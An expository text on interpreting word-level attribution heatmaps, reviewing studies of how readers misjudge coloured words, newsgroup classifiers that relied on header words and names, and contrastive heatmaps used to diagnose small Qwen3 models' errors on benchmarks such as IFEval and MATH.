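Scaling to the maximum also makes every word's colour depend on the largest score. If the marker at the beginning of the chest-pain letter had a relevance of 40, "chest" would fall from 100% to 20% of the strongest colour and "Monday" to 1%. The words' scores would not change, but the letter would look as if hardly anything in it had mattered.

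This happens often with language models. *ADAG* (2026) traced the activity of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input, and found that most of the attribution for neurons in the later layers went to the beginning-of-text marker. The paper suggests that the cause is the "attention sink", a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little content. Attention weights must add up to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no word is useful.

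Tan and colleagues give the same reason for excluding special tokens when scaling their heatmaps. They divide the scores by the largest score among the ordinary tokens and show the special tokens in grey. *ADAG* leaves the marker out of its input attributions. An earlier study of attention in BERT, *Opening the Black Box* (2023), hid the special tokens and rescaled the remaining weights to make subtle patterns easier to see.

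Leaving these tokens out makes the words readable, but it may remove something the model relied on. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, warned that if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs, conclusions drawn only from attention between words are not justified. The same caution applies to relevance scores. Showing the tokens in grey is better than omitting them, because readers can see that the colour scale excludes something. Stating how much relevance the grey tokens received would be better still, because readers would then know how much of the total the colours represent.

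### How readers judge a coloured word

People can misread even a carefully drawn heatmap, as Schuff and colleagues found in the most detailed study of how people read text heatmaps. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, in a different order for each person. They presented the colours as the explanation of a model that classified the reviews' sentiment. For one randomly chosen word in each sentence, the crowdworkers rated how important they thought the word was to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important), giving 7,500 ratings in total.

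Schuff and colleagues deliberately coloured the words using random scores. On a real heatmap of a bad review, "terrible" is usually dark red, and most people would also expect it to matter. If they rate it 7, they may have read the colour or followed their own opinion. With random scores, "terrible" and "the" are each as likely to be pale as dark. The researchers drew new scores for every participant, so each sentence appeared in many different colourings.

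This design also works without deciding which rating is correct for a given shade of red. If words with the same shade consistently get different ratings, something other than the shade must be influencing the readers. To find out what, Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates a separate curve for each possible influence and allows for some people rating higher than others.

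Colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. But several things that had nothing to do with the scores also shifted the ratings:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight characters and then fell. The rise probably comes from the coloured box, which was wider behind longer words. Schuff and colleagues have no full explanation for the fall.
- **Sentence length.** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. A longer sentence contains more shades, which may make people less willing to call any one of them the maximum.
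- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones with the same colour.
- **Order of presentation.** Ratings crept up over the 150 sentences. People may have begun cautiously to leave room for more extreme cases.
- **Rank within the sentence.** A word got a lower rating if other words in its sentence were darker, even if its own colour was the same.

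The effect of sentiment suggests that people partly answered the easier question of which words would matter to them, and their comments support this. One participant saw a full stop in red, could not see why it would be important, and gave it a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color". Participants also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. One gave such a word a 1, commenting that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". This is a problem for shared colour scales, which make many small scores very pale.

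These distortions were small compared with the effect of colour. On the statistical model's underlying scale, one step of the seven-point rating is about two units wide. Going from white to full red shifted a word by more than ten units, while word length shifted it by about one, or half a step. Word length is unlikely to make a white word look crucial, but it could easily reverse how readers rank two words with similar shades, and many questions about a heatmap involve such comparisons.

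### Does the effect hold elsewhere?

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and 3,750 ratings, again using random colours but this time presenting the model as a fact checker. Word length, sentence length and order of presentation again affected the ratings, but the curves differed somewhat. As word length increased, ratings levelled off after about 15 characters instead of falling after eight, perhaps because German words are longer. The effect of order levelled off about halfway through.

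New effects also appeared, with higher ratings for words in capitals and for words with certain grammatical roles, such as numbers and expressions of time like "today". Schuff and colleagues suspect that these features matter more to people judging whether a sentence is true than to people judging whether a review is positive.

A third experiment replaced the random colours with real scores for a sentiment classifier. The scores came from integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. Sixty new participants gave 9,000 ratings, spread evenly over ordinary heatmaps and two alternative displays. For the ordinary heatmaps, the three experiments compare like this:

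| Influence on ratings, apart from colour | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order of presentation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Word frequency | No | No | Yes |
| Position, capitals, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

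Word length is the only influence that appeared in all three experiments. A "No" in the last column is weak evidence that an effect is absent, because each participant saw only 50 ordinary heatmaps in that experiment, instead of 150. Real scores also tend to correlate with word properties, which makes the influences harder to separate. The fairest reading is that people reliably misjudge coloured words, but the details depend on the language, the task and the scores.

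A better attribution method would not solve this. Suppose a method correctly found that "dull" and "lifeless" contributed equally to a negative verdict and coloured them the same shade of red. The English results suggest that readers would still tend to think "lifeless" mattered more, because it is longer.

### Neighbouring words

Heatmaps colour single words, but people read words as parts of phrases. A reader who sees a dark "New" in "New York" may struggle to judge "York" separately. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They had 100 crowdworkers rate words in 150 Wikipedia sentences under the pretence that a model was separating facts from non-facts. The colours were random for 64 participants and came from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, for the other 36.

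To find out whether phrases mattered, the researchers separated neighbouring words that form a phrase, such as "ice hockey", from other neighbouring words. They counted a pair as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often.

When the colours were random, a moderately coloured word seemed more important if the word to its left was darker and the two formed a phrase. If the neighbours did not form a phrase, a darker word on either side made the word seem less important.

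With SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came instead from the neighbour on the right, and it raised or lowered the rating depending on how dark the rated word was. The researchers suspect this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. Neighbours clearly affect the ratings, but nobody could yet use these results to predict how a particular pair of words will look to a reader. Using new texts and both kinds of scores, the study also confirmed the effects of word length, order of presentation, capitals and grammatical role.

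An obvious response is to colour phrases instead of words. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets users group words and gives each group one score. This should remove confusion within a group, although neighbouring groups could still cause confusion at its edges. It also gives the user more influence over the explanation. For example, a user who groups "not" and "bad" will see a single score for "not bad", while one who separates them will see two scores that may point in opposite directions.

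### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third experiment. One replaced the colours with a bar chart, separate from the text, that gave each word's bar the same amount of space. Word length therefore didn't affect the amount of colour, and readers could compare each bar with the top and bottom of the chart.

The bars almost completely removed the effect of word length. They also lowered ratings overall, which is neither good nor bad, since there is no correct rating for a given score. But they did not remove the influence of a word's rank within its sentence. Schuff and colleagues had expected them to, because a bar that fills half its space should look half full however full the other bars are.

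Another problem with bars is that people may not want them. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts each sort 200 research abstracts by type of study. The system showed either plain text or text with words highlighted by background shading, darker text or bars underneath. Bars scored between 1.57 and 1.75 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the type of study, while shading scored up to 2.58. On a questionnaire about workload, the average frustration score was 49 for bars, 30 for shading and 28 for plain text.

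The experts did not find any of these displays very useful. They found the model's stated probability far more useful, rating it over 4 out of 5 on average. This may be partly because the highlighted scores were attention weights, which do not measure how much each word contributed to the output. The differences in workload are very uncertain because there were only five participants.

Schuff and colleagues tested whether people could read a score without distortion, while Carvallo and colleagues asked whether people found the display helpful, so bars could well be both more accurate and less pleasant. Shading seems the sensible choice for a quick look at a long document. Bars make more sense for comparing two words' scores, though the numbers are better still for a definite answer.

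The other remedy kept the heatmap but corrected its colours. Schuff and colleagues used their first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words paler or darker in many small steps. For the sentence "Great people !", their statistical model predicted that the procedure would remove 94.9% of the distortion. The third experiment tested whether the correction worked in practice.

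The correction removed the gradual rise in ratings during the experiment, but it replaced the distortion from word length with a different, equally strong one. It did not help with most of the other influences either. A more basic problem is that two words with the same score can have different shades after the correction, so anyone who checks the colours against the numbers will think the heatmap contains a mistake. A correction based on one group of readers may also be wrong for another.

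### Written summaries

A sentence can replace the colours, such as "the words 'oil' and 'supply' were most important for this prediction". In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of writing such sentences. One filled in templates with the highest-scoring words or phrases. The other gave the text and its scores to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to explain them.

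Ten people with a background in computational linguistics used the summaries and ordinary heatmaps to guess what BERT had predicted for 80 film reviews and 120 news articles. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much each explanation helped them guess.

| Explanation | Correct guesses, films | Helpfulness, films | Correct guesses, news | Helpfulness, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 4.73 | 79.8% | 5.26 |
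| Template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 79.5% | 4.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 77.6% | 5.63 |

For the news articles, people rated GPT-3.5's summaries the most helpful but guessed slightly worse with them than with heatmaps. The gap was wider for articles that BERT had misclassified, where people guessed correctly 64.5% of the time with the summaries and 70.2% with the heatmaps. For misclassified film reviews, people guessed better with the summaries (84.7%) than with the heatmaps (74.5%). Ratings of helpfulness are therefore a poor guide to how much people have learned about the model.

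GPT-3.5 also made mistakes that cannot occur in a heatmap. In one summary, it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". In another, it listed "group" and "growth" as important although they had some of the lowest scores in the text. It interpreted negative scores correctly for all the news articles but for only 72.5% of the film reviews, probably because it treated negative scores as negative opinions. In a negative review, a word with a negative score counted against the negative classification, so it is often a word of praise.

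Templates avoid these errors because a program copies the words and their scores directly. However, Feldhus and colleagues concede that the templates are repetitive, and participants rated them less helpful than heatmaps. People liked the context that GPT-3.5 added to its summaries, such as a remark that certain words are associated with business. Such remarks come from GPT-3.5's general knowledge, and the scores don't show that BERT used the same association.

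A more recent system, ELIA, tries to catch mistakes by checking each summary. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes the process. A language model that can also read images receives the heatmap and a list of the main scores, writes an explanation, and splits it into separate claims. A program checks claims about numbers against the data, and the same model judges whether the more general claims are plausible.

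The checks confirmed between 86.8% and 91.8% of the claims about heatmaps, depending on the attribution method. But a claim can pass even when the scores don't fully support it. One summary claimed that a high score between a full stop and the word "It" suggested the model had "recognized the need to start a new sentence". ELIA marked this as verified because both tokens had scores above 0.16. Those scores show a strong link between the tokens, but not that the model recognised anything.

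Judging general claims by their plausibility has the same weakness as judging a heatmap by its plausibility. Eidt and Feldhus try to limit this weakness by giving the checker fixed rules, but the rules cannot add evidence that is missing from the scores.

In a study with 18 computer science students, ELIA's heatmap page got the lowest ease-of-use rating in the system, and students described heatmaps as confusing. They still answered almost all the comprehension questions correctly, and novices averaged 95%. Eidt and Feldhus credit the summaries with helping beginners catch up. That may be true, but the questions may also have been easy, and the study had no group that used the heatmaps without summaries.

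The largest recent comparison shows that people's preference for an explanation can differ greatly from its accuracy. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare written explanations with LRP highlighting for a system that detects fake product reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), the average ratings were 1.31 for being understandable and 1.22 for trust. Answers to most of the questions were so closely related that they probably reflect one strong general preference.

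The task did not favour highlighting because real and fake reviews use much the same words. People judge them by things like contradictions, exaggerated praise and too much detail, which are hard to show by colouring single words. One written explanation pointed out that the reviewer had bought the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. A reader using the heatmap would have had to notice that contradiction without help.

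But the language model that wrote the explanations classified each review itself instead of translating the LRP scores into words. Naveed and colleagues had first interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, and they told the model to justify its answers with the same kinds of clues. In a second prompt, they asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". They acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations were faithful to any classifier. Participants preferred explanations built around the way people already think about fake reviews, and would probably have liked them just as much if the classifier had relied on something else.

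## What heatmaps revealed about two newsgroup classifiers

Arras and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a linear classifier on the same newsgroup posts. The two were almost equally accurate, but their heatmaps looked very different. The comparison is useful because the linear classifier is simple enough for a reader to work out what each word added to its score and check whether an odd-looking heatmap is wrong.

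### The posts and the classifiers

The 20 Newsgroups collection comes from Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web. The UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) describes it as about 1,000 articles from each of twenty groups. Their topics range from ice hockey to cryptography, and some are closely related, such as PC hardware and Mac hardware.

Arras and colleagues used a version of the collection that splits the posts by date, with 11,314 for training and 7,532 for testing. They removed headers (the technical lines above each message), numbers and punctuation, and kept at most 400 tokens of each post. They did not filter out signatures or quoted messages.

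The linear classifier is a support vector machine that represents each post as a "bag of words", which records how often each word occurs but not the order. Its vocabulary contains 70,631 distinct words. It classified 80.10% of the test posts correctly, compared with 80.19% for the network, a difference of about seven posts. The network processes two words at a time. Versions that processed one or three words at a time scored 79.79% and 79.75%, respectively.

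Arras and colleagues attribute the tie to the task, since most topics have their own vocabulary and a weighted sum of words can separate them well. They cite earlier work in which convolutional networks outperformed linear classifiers only on collections with millions of documents.

### One post, four heatmaps

For their main example, Arras and colleagues chose a sci.space post that both classifiers had categorized correctly. The post is a good test case because it discusses sickness among astronauts and so contains words about both space and medicine. For each classifier, they drew one heatmap with sci.space as the target and another with sci.med, the medicine newsgroup.

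When the target class was medicine, the linear classifier's heatmap strongly coloured "the", "is" and "of", some as evidence for the class and some as evidence against it. It also coloured "sickness", "mental" and "distress" blue, marking them as evidence against medicine. The network's heatmaps coloured far fewer words, and most of those were obviously related to the topic.

The classifiers also treated the word "weightlessness" differently. It did not occur in any training post, so the linear classifier had no weight for it and its heatmap for space did not highlight the word. The network gave it relevance because the word2vec embeddings, which come from a much larger body of text, place words with similar meanings close together. The network could therefore treat "weightlessness" much like the space words in its training posts. The heatmaps made this difference easy to see, but on this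 test set the ability to use unfamiliar words did not make the network noticeably more accurate.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) includes what looks like the same post. In its heatmap for medicine, "sickness", "body" and "discomfort" are red, while "ride", "astronaut" and "Shuttle" are blue. Samek and colleagues say that the network chose medicine and that this was correct. If the post is the same, they probably mistook a rejected class's heatmap for an explanation of the network's choice. This mistake is easy to make because LRP can produce red words for any class, including one that the network rejected.

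### Why the linear classifier coloured "the"

Arras and colleagues treat the colours on "the", "is" and "of" as a flaw in the linear classifier, and conclude that the network is better at identifying relevant words. The network's heatmap is clearly easier to read, but the linear classifier's untidy heatmap may still be accurate.

For a linear classifier, LRP gives each word a score equal to its value times its weight, plus a share of the bias. The classifier adds up these same products to compute its output, so if "the" is dark red for medicine, the most likely reason is that "the" added a lot to the medicine score.

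The way Arras and colleagues computed the words' values makes this less surprising. They multiplied the number of times a word occurs in the post by

1 + log((1 + N)/(1 + n)),

where N is the number of training posts and n is the number of those that contain the word. The purpose of such formulas is to give common words less influence. But this one never falls below 1, even for a word that occurs in every post. Suppose "the" occurs 15 times in a post and in every training post, so that its value is 15. A technical term that occurs once in the post and in only ten training posts gets about 7.9 (with natural logarithms). The classifier therefore receives "the" as the larger input, and even a modest weight can turn it into a large contribution. Arras and colleagues mention the minimum of 1 as part of the reason why the classifier does not ignore such words.

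The classifier rescales each post's values to make their squares add up to one, so deleting a word changes the values of all the others. If "the" has a value of 0.5 after rescaling, deleting it raises every other value by about 15%. The relevance of "the" is therefore exact as a term in the sum, but it does not exactly predict how the score would change if the classifier were run again without the word.

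The weights of other linear classifiers confirm that these models often rely on words with no clear link to the topic. *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, an example in the manual of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses four of the newsgroups and ranks words by their weight multiplied by their average value in the training posts. The top five for atheism were "keith", "god", "atheists", "people" and "caltech". "Keith" and "caltech" were on the list because someone called Keith often posted from a Caltech address. After the developers removed headers, signatures and quotations, the top five were "don" (presumably from "don't"), "people", "say", "religion" and "post".

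This ranking comes directly from the classifier and its training data, so no attribution method could have introduced errors. An accurate heatmap of such a classifier would have to highlight "don" and "say", even if they seem odd. The word "the" could not appear in the ranking because the example leaves out common English words.

### Why "sickness" may have turned blue

The blue on "sickness", "mental" and "distress" is harder to interpret. Arras and colleagues write that the classifier "mistakenly" treats these words as evidence against medicine. They may be right. The weights depend on which words occurred in which training posts, and "distress" may have been more common in groups about politics or religion. In that case, the classifier learned a misleading association and the heatmap shows it correctly.

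The bias may also explain why "sickness" is blue, though this is an inference from the formula, not a finding by Arras and colleagues. The classifier learned to separate medicine from nineteen other groups, so about 95% of the training posts came from those other groups. Its bias for medicine is therefore probably negative. A share of that bias could have turned "sickness" blue even if the word slightly raised the medicine score, as happened to "time" in the invented four-word document.

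However, the bias can only explain a faint blue. A word with a weight of zero gets the same negative share of the bias, and no word that supported medicine can score lower than that. If "sickness" is bluer than a word with zero weight, its own weight must be negative, so the classifier counted it against medicine. Because the model is linear, printing the weight would settle the question.

### Why the network's heatmap is tidier

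Arras and colleagues attribute the sparse colouring to max-pooling, so at least part of the heatmap's tidiness comes from the network's design. They add that the sparsity makes the heatmap much easier to read.

A sparse heatmap partly reflects what the network learned to detect, because max-pooling alone does not guarantee sparsity. A post of 400 tokens has 399 two-word windows, and the network has 800 filters, so every window could in principle produce the maximum response for at least one filter. For most words to stay blank, either many filters must respond most strongly to the same few windows, or the maximum responses elsewhere must be weak or cancel out.

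The linear classifier instead adds up every word it knows, so a medical word contributes whether or not the post contains better ones.

The network also scores each occurrence of a word separately, which gives its heatmaps another advantage: they can colour a word in one phrase and leave it blank in the next. The linear classifier gives "the" a single score for the whole post, so every occurrence gets the same colour, and a common word that matters a little can spread colour over the entire page.

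Both heatmaps are probably broadly faithful and look different because the models work differently. The network's heatmap is more pleasant to read and probably closer to what a person would mark. Calling the network "more explainable" confuses these qualities with accuracy of explanation, which is higher for the linear classifier. The linear classifier's full calculation fits into one line, and its heatmap would be exact if it showed the bias separately.

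### The explanatory power index

Arras and colleagues examined one post's heatmap and also proposed the explanatory power index, a number for comparing how explainable two models are. The index is based on the idea that good relevance scores should pick out the meaning of a document, so a summary built from them should reveal its topic.

To calculate the index for the network, they turned each test post into a summary of 300 numbers. One version multiplies each word's embedding by the word's relevance and adds up the results:

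d = Σₜ Rₜxₜ,

where xₜ is the embedding of the word at position t and Rₜ is its relevance. The other version, which they call element-wise, keeps a separate relevance for each of the 300 numbers in the embedding:

dᵢ = Σₜ Rᵢₜxᵢₜ.

This lets it use only the part of a word's meaning that mattered for the class, which helps with words that have several meanings. For the linear classifier, the summary is the list of relevance scores for all 70,631 words, with zeros for words that are not in the post.

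They then split the summaries into two random halves. For each summary in one half, they predicted its newsgroup by a vote among the most similar summaries in the other half. They repeated this with ten random splits and different numbers of voting summaries. The index is the best average accuracy.

| Summary | Numbers per post | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Network, element-wise LRP | 300 | 0.8076 |
| Linear classifier, LRP | 70,631 | 0.7978 |
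| Network, one LRP score per word | 300 | 0.7847 |
| Word counts adjusted for rarity, no classifier | 70,631 | 0.7592 |
| Embeddings weighted by rarity, no classifier | 300 | 0.6816 |

Arras and colleagues conclude that the network has more explanatory power. The gap between 0.8076 and 0.7978 is about 37 of the roughly 3,750 posts in each half. It was statistically significant only at the 0.10 level, a weaker standard than the 0.05 level at which LRP beat the summaries made without a classifier.

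A bigger problem for comparing the heatmaps is that the network's index is higher than the linear classifier's only with element-wise scores, which a heatmap cannot show. With one score per word, as in a heatmap, the network's index is 0.7847, which is lower than the linear classifier's. The scores that a reader sees therefore rank the two classifiers in the opposite order from the one the heatmaps suggest.

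The index may also have little to do with explanation. Arras and colleagues computed the scores for each post using the class that the model had predicted, a sensible choice that kept the summaries from depending on the correct answers. But the summaries can still reveal the model's prediction, because every post that the model assigned to medicine has scores that emphasise evidence for medicine. Both models are right about 80% of the time, so recovering their predictions alone would give an index of about 0.80, which is close to what both scored. The summaries made without a classifier did not contain this information.

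The sensitivity analysis results support the same conclusion. Its element-wise scores on the network reached 0.7993, slightly above the 0.7978 that LRP reached on the linear classifier, even though they do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. LRP still did better than sensitivity analysis on every model, but only slightly.

The index measures how well relevance scores, combined with a particular way of representing words, sort posts by topic. This is useful, and doing it with 300 numbers instead of 70,631 is an achievement. The index does not measure whether the scores match the model's calculation, which Arras and colleagues tested separately by deleting words, or whether people understand the model better. A model could even score higher by relying on a shortcut. If every post in one newsgroup contained the same irrelevant word, summaries dominated by that word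 would be very easy to sort.

### Atheism, Christianity and "Posting"

Ribeiro and colleagues found such a word in the same collection. Much of their atheism and Christianity classifier's 94% accuracy came from "Posting" and other words in the headers, which they had left in the posts. The classifier was a support vector machine with a curved boundary between the classes, so unlike the linear classifier, it had no single weight per word to look up, and they needed LIME to find out which words it used.

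The words come from a header line called NNTP-Posting-Host, which identifies the computer a message came from. *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a programmer's note on a change to scikit-learn, explains that the line is more common in some groups than in others and that many classifiers have "nntp", "posting" and "host" among their most informative words.

To find out how much this mattered, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They also trained a second classifier on posts after removing many of the words that would not be useful elsewhere.

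| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time on the web pages, so the original classifier did only slightly better than chance. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by their accuracy on newsgroup posts would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages. Web pages differ from newsgroup posts in many ways besides the header words, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of those words, and even the cleaned classifier lost almost 20 points. But the original lost almost 37, and the removed words are the obvious reason for the difference.

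This evidence is missing for "the" in the linear classifier's heatmap. "Posting" is useless outside the newsgroups, but the frequency of "the" might reflect the style of medical writing anywhere, even though the two words look equally out of place. The heatmap only gives a reason to test the linear classifier on medical texts from other sources, which would show whether the classifier's dependence on such words is a defect.

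Another check supports LIME's account of the atheism classifier. *LIME*, a 2016 blog post about the method, describes a different kind of classifier for the same two groups, which gave one message a 0.57 probability of belonging to the atheism group. LIME's weights for "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12, so removing both words should lower the probability to 0.31. Removing them lowered it to about that level.

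Such a check is useful because LIME relies on random samples. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to the resulting noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues report that, even with the headers removed, the classifier used the names of people who posted often. scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* describes the same problem in another classifier, which used "henry" and "toronto" to recognise posts about space. When the developers stripped headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts, its F-score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.77. The network and the linear classifier of Arras and colleagues could also have benefited from names in signatures and quotations, so their 80% may overstate how well both perform.

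### Whether people could spot the worse classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people without training in machine learning could use the explanations. They recruited crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of religion and showed them the original and the cleaned classifier side by side. Each person saw six posts, with up to six highlighted words per classifier, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. A hundred people took part in each version of the experiment.

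People chose the better classifier 89% of the time when they saw LIME explanations of carefully chosen posts. Ribeiro and colleagues selected posts whose explanations together covered as many important words as possible, so that people did not see the same few words six times. People did considerably worse when the posts were random. They did somewhat worse with a simpler method that removed the most influential words one by one, but still well enough to show that LIME was not essential.

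The 89% is impressive, but these two classifiers were easy to judge. The researchers had made the better classifier by removing words that looked useless, so the one with more sensible-looking explanations was bound to be better. People who just preferred sensible words would have answered correctly. Shown the two classifiers from Arras and colleagues, they would presumably have preferred the network, although it was no more accurate. They might also have missed a shortcut based on religious words.

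In another experiment, crowdworkers tried to repair the original classifier. Each saw ten posts, each with ten highlighted words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues removed those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other people. They started with ten people and had 250 classifiers after three rounds.

On average, the repairs took less than eleven minutes per classifier and removed about 200 words when the researchers chose the posts carefully, or 157 when they chose them at random. Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more with the carefully chosen posts. Users largely agreed on which words to remove. Of an average of 200 words selected, at least half of the users had picked 174. Their agreement shows that they shared an idea of which words belong in a discussion of religion, and the improvement on the web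 pages, which none of them knew about, shows that the idea was a good guide for this classifier.

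## What heatmaps show about language-model errors

A newsgroup classifier produces one prediction per post, so it is obvious which output to explain. A language model scores its whole vocabulary for every token it generates, and its earlier tokens become part of the input. To make a heatmap of a bad reply, the user first has to decide which token was wrong and which token should have appeared instead.

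Tan and colleagues did this for failures on four public tests, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, MATH tests whether it can solve mathematics problems, and EvalPlus tests whether it can write code. GAIA2 tests agents that work with simulated apps such as a calendar and a file system.

### Choosing two tokens to compare

The procedure has three steps:

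1. Find the first wrong token. Four large language models each proposed one, and human annotators checked the majority's choice.
2. Find a contrast token that would have led to a better answer. The researchers took the highest-ranked suitable token among the model's own top ten. If there was none, they tried the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and after that they looked for one by hand.
3. Subtract the contrast token's score from the wrong token's score, and use AttnLRP to divide the difference among the tokens of the input.

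Comparing two tokens matches how people ask for explanations. Besch and Gerstenberg point out in *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* that explanations are contrastive, although people rarely mention the alternative they have in mind. "Why did the model write a comma?" usually means "Why did it write a comma instead of something that was allowed?"

The subtraction removes whatever supported both tokens equally. Suppose the last word before the error adds 5.0 to the score of a comma and 4.8 to the score of "and", because either can follow a noun. That word would be dark red in a heatmap of the comma alone, but it scores only 0.2 with the contrastive target. But a blank word may have had either no influence or a strong, similar influence on both tokens.

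Most failures never got as far as a heatmap:

| Test | Failures | Average length in tokens | Failures with a clean pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |
| MATH | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |

On IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers excluded about two thirds of the failures because they found no suitable contrast token. On EvalPlus, the most common problem was that they could not identify a first wrong token. A program can be badly designed without any one token being the mistake. The results therefore apply to errors that start at a recognisable point and are easy to repair. They probably don't cover cases where an agent gradually reasons its way to a bad plan.

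Even choosing which token to explain is partly a matter of judgement. On the three tests with short inputs, at least two of the four language models picked the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens no more than three places apart in 87% to 89%. Moving the target by even one token means explaining a different output. The choice of contrast token seems to matter less. When Tan and colleagues tried three other contrast pairs for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten most positive tokens stayed the same.

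### The forbidden comma

One IFEval prompt is a request for a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan, with the instruction "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. The word "and" would have followed the rule, so it serves as the contrast token. Red marks words that favoured the comma, and blue marks words that favoured "and".

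The word "commas" was clearly blue in the heatmap for Qwen3-4B but not in the one for Qwen3-0.6B, though both models read the same prompt and the same opening words. Most readers would expect it to be blue. Tan and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-0.6B gave too little weight to the word that mattered most.

When larger models were run on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B, they preferred the right token in most cases. Many heatmaps can be compared at once by adding up the relevance in three parts of the input: the instruction, the rest of the request, and the answer so far. The instruction's total relevance was not negative in the smallest model but became clearly negative in the larger ones. Where a larger model still made the mistake, the totals hardly changed.

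This result is partly arithmetic, because the relevance scores add up to the score difference, apart from what the biases and softmax absorb. A model that prefers "and" to the comma has a negative difference, so its relevance has to become more negative somewhere. The heatmaps show that this happened in all three parts. That is consistent with larger models paying more attention to the instruction, but it doesn't single out the instruction as the reason they improved.

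The same caution applies to a second experiment, on Olmo-3-7B-Think at successive stages of training. As the model's errors disappeared, relevance became more negative. The largest changes came early, mostly in the request and the answer so far, while the instruction's relevance fell more steadily.

### Which errors the heatmaps explained

Tan and colleagues sorted the clean cases into three groups: those where the heatmap alone revealed a reason for the error, those where they also needed an attribution graph, and those where neither revealed one. An attribution graph divides the same score difference among the model's internal states, layer by layer. The heatmap was enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, but on MATH a large share of errors stayed unexplained even with the graph.

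A closer analysis covers 57 clean cases from the three short-input tests, considerably fewer than the table's percentages imply. The heatmap gave no clue in 23 of them (40%).

In one of the mathematics errors, Qwen3-0.6B was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20, which is about 1.415. It had correctly written "1.4" but then ranked the digit 0 above the digit 1. A heatmap could colour "1.0175" and "20", which are the right numbers to use, but a score for each input token cannot show what the network did wrong with them. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining such errors may require tracing individual neurons.

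In another mathematics case, the graph traced the wrong choice mainly to the beginning-of-text marker, which the heatmaps leave out of their colour scale, and only slightly to the reasoning in the prompt.

The researchers divided the errors they could explain into those with too little relevance on relevant tokens, those with too much on irrelevant tokens, and those with both. Too little relevance was the most common pattern on all four tests. Of 20 IFEval cases, 14 had too little relevance, one had too much, and five had both.

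It is not always obvious whether a heatmap gives a clue to an error. One prompt asked for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, but told the model to repeat the request word for word first. Qwen3-0.6B repeated the request and then wrote "First" where it should have opened the brackets. Tan and colleagues counted this heatmap as offering little insight, because the words about brackets were clearly blue and the model made the mistake anyway. In the graph, "First" gained much of its lead in later layers.

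But "First" was also strongly red in the prompt, where it is the first word after the request. The model had apparently just kept copying. Another reader could reasonably have called the heatmap a good explanation.

### How often two readers agreed

Two annotators independently labelled the outcome of each case and, where they had an explanation, the failure pattern. Before they discussed their labels, they agreed this often:

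| Test | Agreed on the outcome | Agreed on the failure pattern |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 15 of 21 (71%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |
| MATH | 8 of 16 (50%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| EvalPlus | 9 of 19 (47%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

Each column has three possible labels, so two people choosing at random would agree a third of the time, or more often if they favoured the same label. If both had assigned failure patterns at random in the proportions of those 20 IFEval cases, they would have agreed more than half the time. The actual agreement of 39% is very uncertain because it comes from only 18 cases, but it doesn't suggest that the annotators saw the same thing.

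After discussing the definitions, the annotators agreed on the outcome in 30 of 34 EvalPlus cases and on the failure pattern in 20 of 24. The main results use the post-discussion labels.

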